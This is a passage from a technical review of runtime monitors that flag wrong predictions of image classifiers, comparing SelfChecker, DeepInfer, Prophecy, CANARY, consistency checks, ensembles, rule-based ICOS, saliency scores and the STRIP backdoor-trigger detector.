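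SelfChecker's advice on the correct label was much less useful than its alarms. Following it raised accuracy by an average of 0.14 percentage points on the ten-class datasets and lowered it by 0.65 points on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 results for ConvNet, the smallest network, show why. ConvNet misclassified 1,955 of 10,000 images. SelfChecker flagged about 1,210 of these errors and 164 correct predictions, but following its advice added only 18 correct answers. If the advice replaced the network's answer at every alarm, it made those 164 correct predictions wrong and so must have corrected about 182 errors. That is 15% of the flagged errors, whereas picking one of the other nine labels at random would correct 11%.

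Xiao and colleagues also tested SelfChecker on two networks that steer self-driving cars, where it had to flag abnormal steering angles. It caught 99% of the abnormal cases for one network and 93% for the other. Because such cases were rare, only about a third of the alarms were correct for the first network and just under a quarter for the second.

### Rules and boxes

Other monitors, such as DeepInfer and Prophecy, check explicit conditions instead of estimating densities. Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) compared these two with SelfChecker in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*.

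DeepInfer starts from a condition on the network's output, such as a value of at least 0.95, and works backwards to find the conditions the input must satisfy. Suppose the last unit computes 2*a* − *b* + 1 from two numbers *a* and *b*. Its output is at least 0.95 whenever 2*a* − *b* is at least −0.05, which becomes the condition on the previous layer. DeepInfer repeats this step until it reaches the input, approximating the non-linear functions along the way. It then uses validation data to set a threshold for how often an input may violate the conditions, and labels each new prediction correct, incorrect or uncertain. DeepInfer reads the layers' weights in advance and needs only the input when in use. It was designed for tables with a modest number of columns, such as records of bank customers.

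Prophecy learns its rules from examples. Its user supplies inputs marked by whether the network classified them correctly, and Prophecy grows a decision tree for each layer. Each path through a tree is a rule about neuron values, for instance that a prediction is probably wrong if one neuron is above 0.3 and another is below 1.1. The layers then vote, and a tie counts as uncertain. Prophecy originally served to prove and explain properties of networks, and Pinconschi and colleagues were the first to use it to detect errors. (Two of the study's four authors had helped to develop it. AntidoteRT applies the same kind of rule to triggers.)

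*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) uses a simpler shape, a box bounded by the smallest and largest values each neuron in a layer takes over a set of reference inputs. Checking whether a new input's values lie inside the box takes two comparisons per neuron.

A single box can enclose a lot of empty space. Wu and colleagues give an example with five points in two dimensions: (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.1, 0.5) towards the upper left, and (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2) towards the lower right. One box around all five runs from 0.1 to 1.0 in the first dimension and from 0.2 to 1.0 in the second. It contains (0.5, 0.6), which is not close to any of them. Wu and colleagues therefore group nearby points first and draw a box around each group. In the example, one box surrounds the first three points and another surrounds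 the last two, and neither contains (0.5, 0.6). To measure how much less space the small boxes enclose, they divide the large box into 25 cells and count how many the small boxes touch, which is 7 in this case.

An earlier box monitor recorded only correct behaviour. Wu and colleagues draw one set of boxes from inputs that the network classified correctly and another from inputs that it got wrong. They accept an input that falls only in the first set, call it uncertain if it falls in both, and reject it otherwise. A developer can investigate uncertain verdicts by making the boxes smaller. If this removes the overlap between the two sets, the original boxes were too coarse. If the overlap remains, the layer mixes right and wrong cases, and a monitor that reads only that layer will have trouble separating them. However, smaller boxes are also more likely to leave out correctly classified inputs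 that are slightly unusual.

### What the replication study could reproduce

Pinconschi and colleagues first tried to repeat the published results of DeepInfer and SelfChecker, then ran both monitors, along with Prophecy, on the same data. They used 29 small networks for four tabular datasets (bank marketing, German credit, house prices and diabetes) and one image network, the CIFAR-10 ConvNet that Xiao and colleagues released.

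In a replication on CIFAR-10, SelfChecker raised an alarm on 63.99% of wrong predictions and 2.97% of correct ones, close to the 61.89% and 2.04% that Xiao and colleagues reported for the same kind of network. SelfChecker's replication package included only this network, so the other nine results remain unchecked.

Rerunning DeepInfer's released code reproduced the published results for house prices and diabetes but not for bank marketing or German credit. The code had a separate script for each network. Some scripts lacked one branch of the program, and others read precomputed values from a file. For the bank data, even the number of correct predictions differed from the published number. A second table of results could not be reproduced at all, partly because the names of two networks were swapped between folders.

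Only Prophecy ran on both images and tabular data without changes. DeepInfer stopped with an error on images, so Pinconschi and colleagues applied its conditions to an inner layer with fewer values. SelfChecker's density estimate failed on tabular data until they modified the calculation.

### One number for four counts

Pinconschi and colleagues compared the monitors using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines the counts of caught errors (*TP*), false alarms (*FP*), correct predictions without an alarm (*TN*) and missed errors (*FN*).

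$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

A perfect monitor has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, one whose alarms are unrelated to the errors has 0, and one that is always wrong has −1. In the repeated CIFAR-10 test, SelfChecker caught 1,251 errors, missed 704 and raised 239 false alarms on 8,045 correct predictions, for an MCC of 0.68. A monitor that never raises an alarm would be correct on about 80% of the 10,000 predictions, but by convention its MCC is 0.

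MCC also depends on the share of predictions that are wrong. A monitor with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has an MCC of 0.45 if 5% of predictions are wrong and 0.70 if half are. MCC averaged over networks with very different accuracies is therefore hard to interpret.

On the tabular datasets, the published average scores were 0.41 for DeepInfer, 0.33 for SelfChecker and 0.31 for Prophecy. On CIFAR-10, SelfChecker scored 0.69, DeepInfer 0.63 and Prophecy 0.06. Pinconschi and colleagues suspected that Prophecy had too few errors to learn from, since the network classified most of its training images correctly. When they gave it a balanced set of correct and incorrect classifications, its score rose to 0.497.

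There is a problem with these scores, however. The study defines a true positive as an alarm on a wrong prediction, yet it lists 3,938 true positives for DeepInfer on CIFAR-10, where the network made only 1,955 errors. For DeepInfer and Prophecy, it is the false positives and false negatives that add up to the number of errors. The likely explanation is that the evaluation counted an alarm as "true" whenever the *network* was right, which swaps caught errors with false alarms. Swapping them back changes the picture:

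| Monitor on CIFAR-10 | Published MCC | Detection rate after swap | False-alarm rate after swap | MCC after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker (no swap needed) | 0.69 | 64% | 3% | 0.69 |
| DeepInfer | 0.63 | 76% | 49% | 0.22 |
| Prophecy | 0.06 | 10% | 1% | 0.20 |
| Prophecy, balanced data | 0.50 | 73% | 19% | 0.47 |

The same mistake would explain DeepInfer's good scores on the tables. After the swap, it raised an alarm on 75% of the first bank network's wrong predictions, but also on 70% of its correct ones. SelfChecker's scores on the tables have a different fault, because its results for the bank data were calculated as if every network made 538 errors, although ten of the twelve made only about 200. The averages of 0.41, 0.33 and 0.31 are therefore a poor basis for ranking the three monitors, and the study's conclusion that DeepInfer did best on average is unreliable.

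The measurements of time and memory don't depend on these counts. On the tables, each monitor needed only a few seconds. On CIFAR-10 the differences were large:

| Monitor | Set-up time | Time to check the test images | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 32 minutes | 23 minutes | 40 GiB |
| DeepInfer | 56 seconds | 29 seconds | 28 GiB |
| Prophecy | 118 seconds | 26 seconds | 4 GiB |

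Xiao and colleagues measured an average of 35 milliseconds per image for SelfChecker and about 1 millisecond for ConfidNet on a computer with a graphics processor. They considered SelfChecker's time acceptable for medical images or airport security but too slow for driving.

### Why most feature distances repeat the confidence score

A third group of monitors measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training examples. The Mahalanobis distance from the mean *μ* of a class is

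$$d(x)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

where *h* stands for the features and Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. A deviation counts for less in a direction in which the training examples are already spread out. TrustScore instead compares two distances, one to the nearest examples of the predicted class and one to the nearest examples of any other class. A prediction is suspicious if another class is almost as close.

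Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested both as error detectors, along with 17 other scores, on networks that classify ImageNet photographs. They used images unlike the training data in 77 conditions. Of these, 75 came from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths. The others were ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers find hard, and ImageNet-R, which contains renditions of objects such as drawings. These are the average AUROCs for three of the networks:

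| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| TrustScore | 0.8262 | 0.8357 | 0.8073 |
| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

On its own, neither distance matched MSP on any of the three. On ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis distance was worse than chance.

A weak score can still help if it catches errors that MSP misses, so Shin and Kim also combined distances with MSP. Measuring the distance to the predicted class rather than to the whole training set raised the AUROC of the distance alone by 5.6 percentage points on ViT-B/16. When they added MSP, this advantage shrank to about 0.2 points. They argue that training arranges the features so that the last layer can tell the classes apart, and that a distance between classes mostly measures this arrangement, which MSP already reflects.

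They also give a geometric argument for looking beyond MSP. ViT-B/16 has 768 features, and to a first approximation, MSP responds to small changes in them along only one direction and misses changes along the other 767. But the same holds for any score that is a single smooth function of the features. As Shin and Kim acknowledge, the argument shows only that the features could contain information that MSP misses. Experiments are needed to determine whether they contain any that is useful.

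### CANARY, step by step

Shin and Kim built a monitor called CANARY based on these findings. It uses only training images that the network classifies correctly, and it needs no further training.

It first finds the principal components of their features, the directions in which the features vary most. It removes the 512 strongest and keeps the remainder, called the residual:

$$r(x)=(I-VV^\top)(h-\mu)$$

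Here the columns of *V* are the removed directions, and *μ* is the mean over all correctly classified training images. Removing these directions leaves 256 dimensions for ViT-B/16.

Next, CANARY looks up the stored residuals of the predicted class and measures the distance to the 100th nearest one. A large distance means the input is unusual for that class. Shin and Kim preferred this nearest-neighbour distance to fitting a bell curve to each class, because the residuals of several networks have many more extreme values than a bell curve would produce.

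Distance and MSP are on different scales, so CANARY converts both to percentiles. If the distance is larger than for 98% of correctly classified validation images, its value *s*ᵣ is 0.02. If the MSP is higher than for 40% of them, its value *s*ₘ is 0.40. The final score is a weighted sum of logarithms, and a lower score is more suspicious:

$$S=w\ln s_m+(1-w)\ln s_r$$

With a weight *w* of 0.70, this input scores −1.82, while an input with the same MSP and a typical distance (*s*ᵣ = 0.50) would score −0.85. With a weight of 0.95, the scores are −1.07 and −0.91, so the unusual residual matters much less. Shin and Kim choose the weight using ordinary validation images, which gave 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4 and 0.95 for ViT-B/16.

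Removing principal components, the first step, saves storage but barely improves detection once the score is combined with MSP. When they varied the share removed from none to 90%, the AUROC of the combined score changed by at most 0.0021. This fits the finding that the removed part repeats MSP, but contradicts their stronger claim that a detector has to remove that part to be of any use.

### Small gains, but few losses

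In 385 comparisons, covering five networks under 77 conditions, CANARY matched or beat MSP 382 times on excess AURC and 379 times on AUROC. Excess AURC is the part of the area under the risk-coverage curve that a better ranking could remove. CANARY's AUROC was never more than 0.0002 below MSP's. TrustScore matched or beat MSP on AUROC in only 17 comparisons and fell as much as 0.13 below it.

These counts are a poor measure of the size of the benefit. The average AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on ViT-B/16 and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 on EfficientNet-B4. Even on EfficientNet-B4, CANARY correctly ranks fewer than one additional pair in a hundred. The 385 comparisons are also not independent, because the 75 corrupted sets contain altered copies of the same photographs.

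CANARY helps most where MSP is weakest. Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in the last stage of training. On ordinary images, MSP had an AUROC of 0.878 for the first version and 0.865 for the second. CANARY's average gain under shift was 0.08 percentage points for the first and 0.42 for the second. The largest gain on a whole image set was on ImageNet-R with EfficientNet-B4, where the AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.841. A classifier's owner can therefore get a rough idea of whether CANARY is worth adding by first measuring MSP on labelled validation images. CANARY needs little time or storage, about 50 microseconds for a single image and 0.6 GB for the ViT-B/16 residuals.

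Shin and Kim admit that CANARY cannot catch a confident error on an input that looks typical of the wrong class. Suppose a photograph of a husky produces features in the middle of those for wolves. The network is confident and the nearest wolf features are close by, so both parts of the score indicate a reliable prediction. Shin and Kim suggest adding a signal from outside the features, such as a check on the raw image.

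### Does a vote among layers beat a confidence threshold?

Shin and Kim's results give reason to doubt that SelfChecker succeeds because it uses information that MSP lacks. Xiao and colleagues had dismissed softmax confidence because one CIFAR-10 network had an MSP above 70% on 75% of its wrong predictions. That shows the network was overconfident, but a threshold of 95% or 99% may still separate many of those errors from correct predictions. They didn't test such a threshold, and neither did Pinconschi and colleagues.

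SelfChecker has the better published results. On a CIFAR-10 network with 92% accuracy, it caught about 413 of 792 errors and raised 59 false alarms. Gogulapati's MSP threshold, on a network of similar accuracy, caught 425 of 708 errors but raised 575 false alarms. If SelfChecker really performs this well, the inner layers contain a lot of information that MSP misses.

The successful replication calls for caution because it used SelfChecker's own evaluation code. Pinconschi and colleagues could not make it output the verdict for each image, so they confirmed the totals without checking individual alarms. It is also odd that a monitor detects wrong labels so precisely when the labels it suggests instead are barely better than random.

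Shin and Kim's findings don't settle what SelfChecker's vote adds, either. They measured features just before the logits, in large networks and mostly under distribution shift, whereas SelfChecker combines many layers of small networks on familiar kinds of images. Feature distances also did better on small images. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, with one of two networks, Mahalanobis distance alone had an AUROC of 0.793 and MSP had 0.787. With the other network, Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.623, compared with 0.792 for MSP. Measuring what the vote adds would require setting an MSP threshold that raises as many alarms as SelfChecker on the same predictions, then counting the errors each method catches.

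## Can errors be found by checking one answer against others?

A monitor can check a classifier's answer against the same classifier's answers on altered copies of the input, the answers of other classifiers, rules that correct answers obey, or patterns in labelled examples. Each approach works only if the source used for comparison tends to be right when the classifier is wrong. In 2026 tests on clean images, checking whether predictions survived small alterations found errors less reliably than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and took 8 to 15 times as long. In a 2023 test, a majority vote among three classifiers caught at most about half of the errors, partly because they made many of the same mistakes.

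### Altered copies of the same input

A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a rotation of two degrees. If the classifier's answer changes, at least one of its two answers is wrong. Kalita and Singh tested whether such changes reveal errors that MSP misses. They altered each image in six mild ways: a two-degree rotation, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. From the results they computed three scores:

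$$S=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[\hat y^{(k)}=\hat y],\qquad D=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|c-c^{(k)}|,\qquad C=\tfrac12 S+\tfrac12(1-D)$$

Label stability *S* is the share of the *K* copies on which the classifier keeps its original answer *ŷ*. Confidence deviation *D* is the average change in the MSP *c*. The consistency score *C* combines *S* and *D*. Suppose the MSP is 0.90 on the original and 0.88, 0.91, 0.85, 0.90, 0.84 and 0.60 on the copies, and the answer changes only on the last copy. Label stability is then 0.833, confidence deviation is 0.073 and the consistency score is 0.880.

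These are the average AUROCs for separating errors from correct predictions on clean images:

| Networks | MSP | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four convolutional networks, four datasets | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Three vision transformers, four datasets | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| 14 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| 13 networks with a new output layer for CIFAR-10 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |

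Label stability can take only seven values, and most predictions keep their label on nearly every copy, so many errors get the same score as correct predictions. Confidence deviation ignores which class the confidence belongs to, so a change from "cat" at 90% to "dog" at 90% counts as no deviation. Kalita and Singh also tried measures that register such a change, but the best of them raised the average for the convolutional networks only from 0.819 to 0.828. Stronger alterations made the consistency score worse.

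### Why a changed answer adds so little

Kalita and Singh explain the result with an inequality. Let γ be the margin between the two largest logits, and let Δ be the list of changes that an alteration makes to the logits. If the alteration changes the answer, then

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$$

where the double bars stand for the length of Δ. With logits of 4, 2 and 1, the smallest change that closes the margin of 2 lowers the top logit by 1 and raises the next by 1. Its length is √2, so the two sides of the inequality are equal.

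Whether an answer changes therefore depends on the margin and on how far the logits move. The classifier's original output already contains the margin, so altered copies can add information only if the logits of misclassified images move differently from those of correctly classified images that started with the same logits. Kalita and Singh tested this by sorting the images in each of 84 runs into ten groups by margin. Within the groups, the size of the movement separated errors from correct predictions with an average AUROC of 0.515, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

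The inequality also gives a test of stability that takes little computation. The user applies the six alterations to, say, 1,000 unlabelled images and records √2 times the largest movement for each. For a 5% risk level, the threshold is the 951st smallest of these values. The monitor then certifies any new image whose margin exceeds the threshold, without having to alter the image. If new images come from the same source as the original 1,000, at most 5% of them will be both certified and unstable under the six alterations.

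In the experiments, this test certified 23% of images on average, and 98.9% of the certified predictions were correct, compared with 82.6% of the rest. However, the test is a threshold on the margin, so it selects confident predictions much as an MSP threshold would. The guarantee can also hold trivially. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the test certified only 1.2% of images, so the share that were both certified and unstable could not have reached 5%.

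Averaging the predictions on altered copies, called test-time augmentation, worked better than counting disagreements. With mirror images and two-pixel shifts, the average confidence reached an AUROC of 0.939 on the 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.920 for MSP. On the 13 networks with new output layers, the two scores tied at 0.865. Averaging may have helped because it gives a better estimate of the confidence itself.

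### When altered copies help

The argument for redundancy does not hold when something, such as noise, has distorted the classifier's original output. On CIFAR-10 images with four kinds of added noise, the networks' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points, and the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Blurring was the most useful alteration, and a score from blurred copies alone reached an AUROC of 0.878, against 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes part of the noise, which tends to change predictions that the noise caused.

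This benefit is hard to obtain without knowing in advance what kind of corruption the monitor will encounter. When Kalita and Singh trained a formula on labelled images with the same noise as the test images, adding the consistency measures to the confidence scores raised the AUROC by 0.13. When they trained it on clean images, the gain on noisy images fell to 0.009. Training on other kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, gave a gain of 0.002.

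Adversarial examples are another exception. With pixel changes of at most 2/255, the consistency score distinguished attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, whereas MSP did worse than chance. Measuring how far the features moved, instead of changes in the labels and confidences, raised the AUROC to 0.91. An attacker who knows about the monitor can also optimise for stability. With changes of up to 4/255 and a heavy weight on stability, the AUROC of the consistency score fell to 0.09, but the attack changed only 6% of predictions, down from 98%. Kalita and Singh tried only one attack of this kind and do not claim that their score resists better ones.

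### Other models on the same input

Software testers have long compared programs that should do the same job, because if two of them give different answers, at least one has a bug. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, applied this method, differential testing, to neural networks. Their tool starts with several networks for the same task and an unlabelled input that they all classify alike. It picks one network, *j*, and changes the input step by step to increase

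$$\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]-\lambda_1F_j(x)[c]+\lambda_2f_n(x)$$

Here *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] is the probability that network *k* assigns to the shared answer *c*. The change pushes network *j* away from that answer while the others keep it. The last term activates a neuron *n* that previous tests left inactive, which makes the tests more varied. The two λ values set the weights. Users can restrict the changes to realistic ones, such as making the whole picture lighter or darker.

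Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five tasks. They found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network, using 2,000 starting inputs for each. One steering network correctly turned left on a photograph of a road but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

DeepXplore finds faults before deployment, when the tester can change an input until the networks disagree, whereas a monitor has to judge each input as it arrives. DeepXplore also takes the networks' shared answer as its starting point, so it cannot detect errors they all make. Disagreements are harder to find between similar networks. DeepXplore needed 257 steps on average to find one between two copies of a small digit classifier whose training sets differed by 10,000 images, and found none within 1,000 steps when the sets differed by a single image.

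Comparing networks trained on different data can expose a fault in one of the datasets. Pei and colleagues relabelled 30% of the 9s in a training set as 1s, trained one network on it, and trained another on the correct labels. They generated inputs that the two networks classified differently, then searched for the training images most similar to those inputs. This search found 95.6% of the mislabelled images, but the method required a second network trained on data without the fault.

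A deployed monitor can detect errors by having several classifiers vote. Guerriero, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing operational accuracy of CNN-based image classifiers using an oracle surrogate*, used three networks for each of four image sets. They counted a prediction as wrong if the other two networks agreed on a different answer, and left it undecided if all three disagreed. Across the 12 networks, this method caught between 29% and 50% of errors, with false-alarm rates between 0.2% and 4.9%.

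Voting helps even less when the members share most of their computation. Kalita and Singh trained five output layers on the same features. Averaging them gave an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.851 for a single output layer.

Separate models can monitor a commercial product whose internal workings are secret, because they need only the input and the product's final answer. The Ensembled Monitoring Model, published in 2025, does this for software that detects bleeding on brain scans. Several networks analyze the same scan, and their level of agreement with the product indicates how much a radiologist should trust its answer.

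### Rules that correct answers obey

Rules can catch errors without a second classifier. In 2020 Kang and colleagues proposed model assertions, small programs that check a model's recent inputs and outputs for signs of an error. For example, a network that finds objects in traffic video might mark a car in one frame, miss it in the next and mark it again in the third. A real car could not leave and return that quickly, so an assertion that checks for this flickering raises an alarm, however confident the network was. It raises no alarm if the network misses the car in all three frames.

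ICOS, the monitor that Guerriero and colleagues propose, combines rules that software learns from examples with rules that people write from their knowledge of where the classifier is used. For instance, if the camera points at a garden, the classifier should never output the label "airplane". Such a rule causes no false alarms if it is true, but it misses any error where the wrong label is one the rule allows.

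A decision tree learns the second set of rules from the training images by finding which pixel values go with each class. Under one rule, an image might be classed as a 1 if certain pixels are dark and others are light, and ICOS raises an alarm if the classifier gives another answer. For the third set, a group of decision trees learns from labelled validation images which patterns of output probabilities accompany correct predictions. ICOS raises an alarm if any rule is broken, so adding rules can catch more errors but can also cause more false alarms.

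ICOS therefore filters the pixel rules by confidence and support. Support is the number of training images a rule applies to, and confidence is the share of those images it gets right. Confidence alone is not enough, because a rule that applies to only a few images can get them all right by luck. A rule with a true accuracy of 90% has a 73% chance of being right on three images in a row, but less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right on 140. For MNIST, Guerriero and colleagues kept only rules with a confidence of at least 99% and a support of at least 140. Dropping the support requirement raised the detection rate by 9% but multiplied the false-alarm rate by about five. Using every rule raised the detection rate by 20% but multiplied the false-alarm rate by almost fifteen.

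They compared ICOS with SelfChecker, which compares the classifier's answer with its inner layers. The ranges cover three networks for each image set:

| Image set | ICOS: detection rate | ICOS: false-alarm rate | SelfChecker: detection rate | SelfChecker: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76–78% | about 0.8% | 72–84% | 0.5–10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61–69% | 22–29% | 79–83% | 25–35% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 78–84% | 36–46% | 81–84% | 26–45% |
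| CIFAR-100 | 78–82% | 22–28% | 87–89% | 19–31% |

The comparison with SelfChecker is biased in favour of ICOS. The hand-written rules in ICOS assumed that images came from separate sources, such as one that supplied only animals and another that supplied only objects. The image sets do not include this information, so the images must have been assigned to sources using their true labels. This gave ICOS part of the right answer, which SelfChecker did not have. Without the hand-written rules, ICOS caught 58% of errors on CIFAR-10 and only 13% on MNIST.

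The results also weaken the case for SelfChecker. On CIFAR-10, it raised an alarm on at least 24% of correct predictions here, compared with about 3% in the replication by Pinconschi and colleagues. The networks here were less accurate, at 63% to 70%, which may explain part of the difference.

### A test at new hospitals

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, compared a classifier's confidence with two kinds of second opinion as ways to detect errors after a change of hospital. They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a transformer, ViT-B/16, on chest radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They then tested both on 21,834 other NIH radiographs, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network classified up to 12 findings per image, such as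 pneumonia or an enlarged heart, making 303,768 decisions in total. Between 47% and 66% of the positive decisions were wrong, depending on the network and the site.

Chapagai and colleagues used three scores to detect these false positives. The margin is the distance between the finding's logit and the threshold for reporting it. Mirror disagreement is the difference between the probabilities for the radiograph and for its mirror image. The third score uses a saliency map, a heatmap of the areas that contributed most to the answer. It is the share of the heat that falls on the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies. If the chest fills half the image and contains 80% of the heat, the score is 1.6. A value near 1 means that the network relied on the chest no more, for its size, than on the rest of the image.

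They also combined the scores with a formula fitted to half of the NIH test patients, and evaluated it on the other half and at the new hospitals. These are the AUROCs for separating correct from false reported findings:

| Network and site | Margin | Mirror | Saliency | Margin + mirror | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.549 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.616 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
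| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.489 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.660 | 0.579 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.612 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.550 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

The margin was the best single score in five of the six rows, although none of the scores was good. Adding mirror disagreement changed the AUROC by at most 0.018 in either direction. Adding saliency raised it by at most 0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011.

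In Hanoi, adding saliency made the combined score for DenseNet-121 worse. Saliency concentrated on the chest had been slightly more common with false findings at NIH, so the formula treated it as a sign of error. In Hanoi it was more common with correct findings. Much of this reversal probably came from the different mix of findings at the two sites. Refitting the formula with labels from Hanoi corrected the direction, but the gain of 0.009 was within the margin of error.

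Saliency did help detect missed findings once Chapagai and colleagues refitted the formula on local labels. The AUROC rose by 0.030 and 0.052 for the two networks at Stanford, and by 0.024 for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. But they think a hospital would do better to use its labelled cases to reset the thresholds. With the NIH thresholds, DenseNet-121 detected 42% of oedema (fluid in the lungs) cases at NIH but under 1% at Stanford.

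DenseNet-121's heatmap comes from the same numbers as its answer, since the values of the underlying map add up to the finding's logit, apart from a constant and a scale factor. The map can still show where the evidence lies, but the location revealed little about whether an answer was wrong, because a confident false positive usually rests on something inside the chest too. LIME and SHAP, two other ways of drawing the map, also gave scores close to chance at most sites. The NIH results are less certain than the others because software extracted the labels from written reports, so some apparent false positives may be correct.

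### When the second opinion shares the error

All these methods lose power when the second opinion makes the same mistakes as the classifier. Suppose two classifiers each get 500 of 10,000 inputs wrong, and a monitor raises an alarm whenever they disagree. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on about 25 inputs. The table assumes that they then give the same wrong answer:

| Shared errors | Agreement | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Error rate when they agree |
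|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 90.5% | 95% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| 250 | 95% | 50% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 500 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |

The two classifiers agree more often as they share more errors, so a high rate of agreement can mean that the monitor is useless. In the last row they always agree, and their shared answer is no more reliable than one classifier's answer alone.

Real classifiers' errors are far from independent, as the majority vote of Guerriero and colleagues shows. Each of their three MNIST networks misclassified about 4% of images. If the errors were independent, the other two networks would both be right on about 92% of the images that one got wrong, so the vote would catch at least that share of each network's errors. It caught 50%, 41% and 36%. Guerriero and colleagues attribute this to the networks' shared training set.

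In another experiment, they deliberately planted a shared fault by swapping the labels of two digits in the MNIST training set. They then retrained a network and used ICOS and SelfChecker to estimate its accuracy. ICOS did better than SelfChecker when the digits were 2 and 7, because its hand-written rules put them in different groups and so exposed the swap. Both monitors did badly with 6 and 8, which the rules put in the same group. Anything a monitor learns from mislabelled data will tend to confirm the mistake.

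Altered copies have the same weakness, because the same classifier labels them all. Kalita and Singh found an example in the retinal scans of OCTMNIST, where drusen, small deposits under the retina, appear in only 8% of the training images but a quarter of the test images. One network recognised just 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers for them were as stable as its other answers. Kalita and Singh reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the bird and cat pictures from the training data. The network then recognised only 9% of birds and cats, but kept its answer on 82% of their altered copies. For the retinal scans, adjusting the logits to the true class frequencies raised the average share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53%. Those frequencies came from outside the training set, and altered copies could not have supplied them.

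## Can a triggered input be recognised by altering it?

For detecting ordinary errors, testing altered copies of an input is little better than using the classifier's confidence score alone, but it is much more useful for revealing triggers. When a trigger alone decides the answer, the classifier responds abnormally to changes in the rest of the picture, usually by keeping the same answer. STRIP, a 2019 monitor that blends the input with clean images, missed fewer than 2% of triggered images at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 2023 tests on small colour photographs, however, it did no better than chance against triggers that warp the image. Later monitors alter the picture or the network in other ways and detect more kinds of trigger. They can still fail when the alteration destroys the trigger, and most raise false alarms when the answer for a clean image is as stable as for a triggered one.

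### STRIP: blend the input with other pictures

Suppose an attacker has trained a digit classifier to output 7 whenever a white square appears in the bottom right corner. If a clean 8 is blended separately with a 5, a 3 and a 0, the predictions vary because each blend mixes two digits. If the 8 has the square, the prediction stays 7 whichever digit is blended in. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to detect triggered inputs.

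The monitor draws *N* clean images at random, blends each with the incoming image and runs the blends through the classifier. It then averages the entropy of the *N* predictions:

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i p_i^{(n)}\log_2 p_i^{(n)}$$

Here *pᵢ*⁽ⁿ⁾ is the probability of class *i* for blend *n*. STRIP raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold. In this invented example, a classifier knows cats, dogs and horses, and the attacker's target label is "horse":

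| Blend | Clean cat: probabilities | Entropy | Cat with trigger: probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.49 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0.97 | 0, 0.01, 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 1.16 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.97 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 1.20 | | 0.15 |

With a threshold of 0.5, only the second picture causes an alarm. The formula measures how undecided the classifier is about each blend, not whether the blends share a label. If the classifier called the three blends of a clean picture cat, dog and horse, each with 99% confidence, the average would be about 0.08 and STRIP would raise a false alarm. STRIP works because a blend of two clean pictures usually leaves the classifier undecided.

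The owner can set the threshold without any triggered inputs. Gao and colleagues fit a normal curve to the average entropies of clean images and cut off its lowest 1%, or whatever false-alarm rate the owner accepts. For one CIFAR-10 network, a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30 put the 1% threshold at 0.28. The curve is less reliable for very low false-alarm rates. On MNIST, the threshold for a rate of 0.05% was below zero, although entropy cannot be negative.

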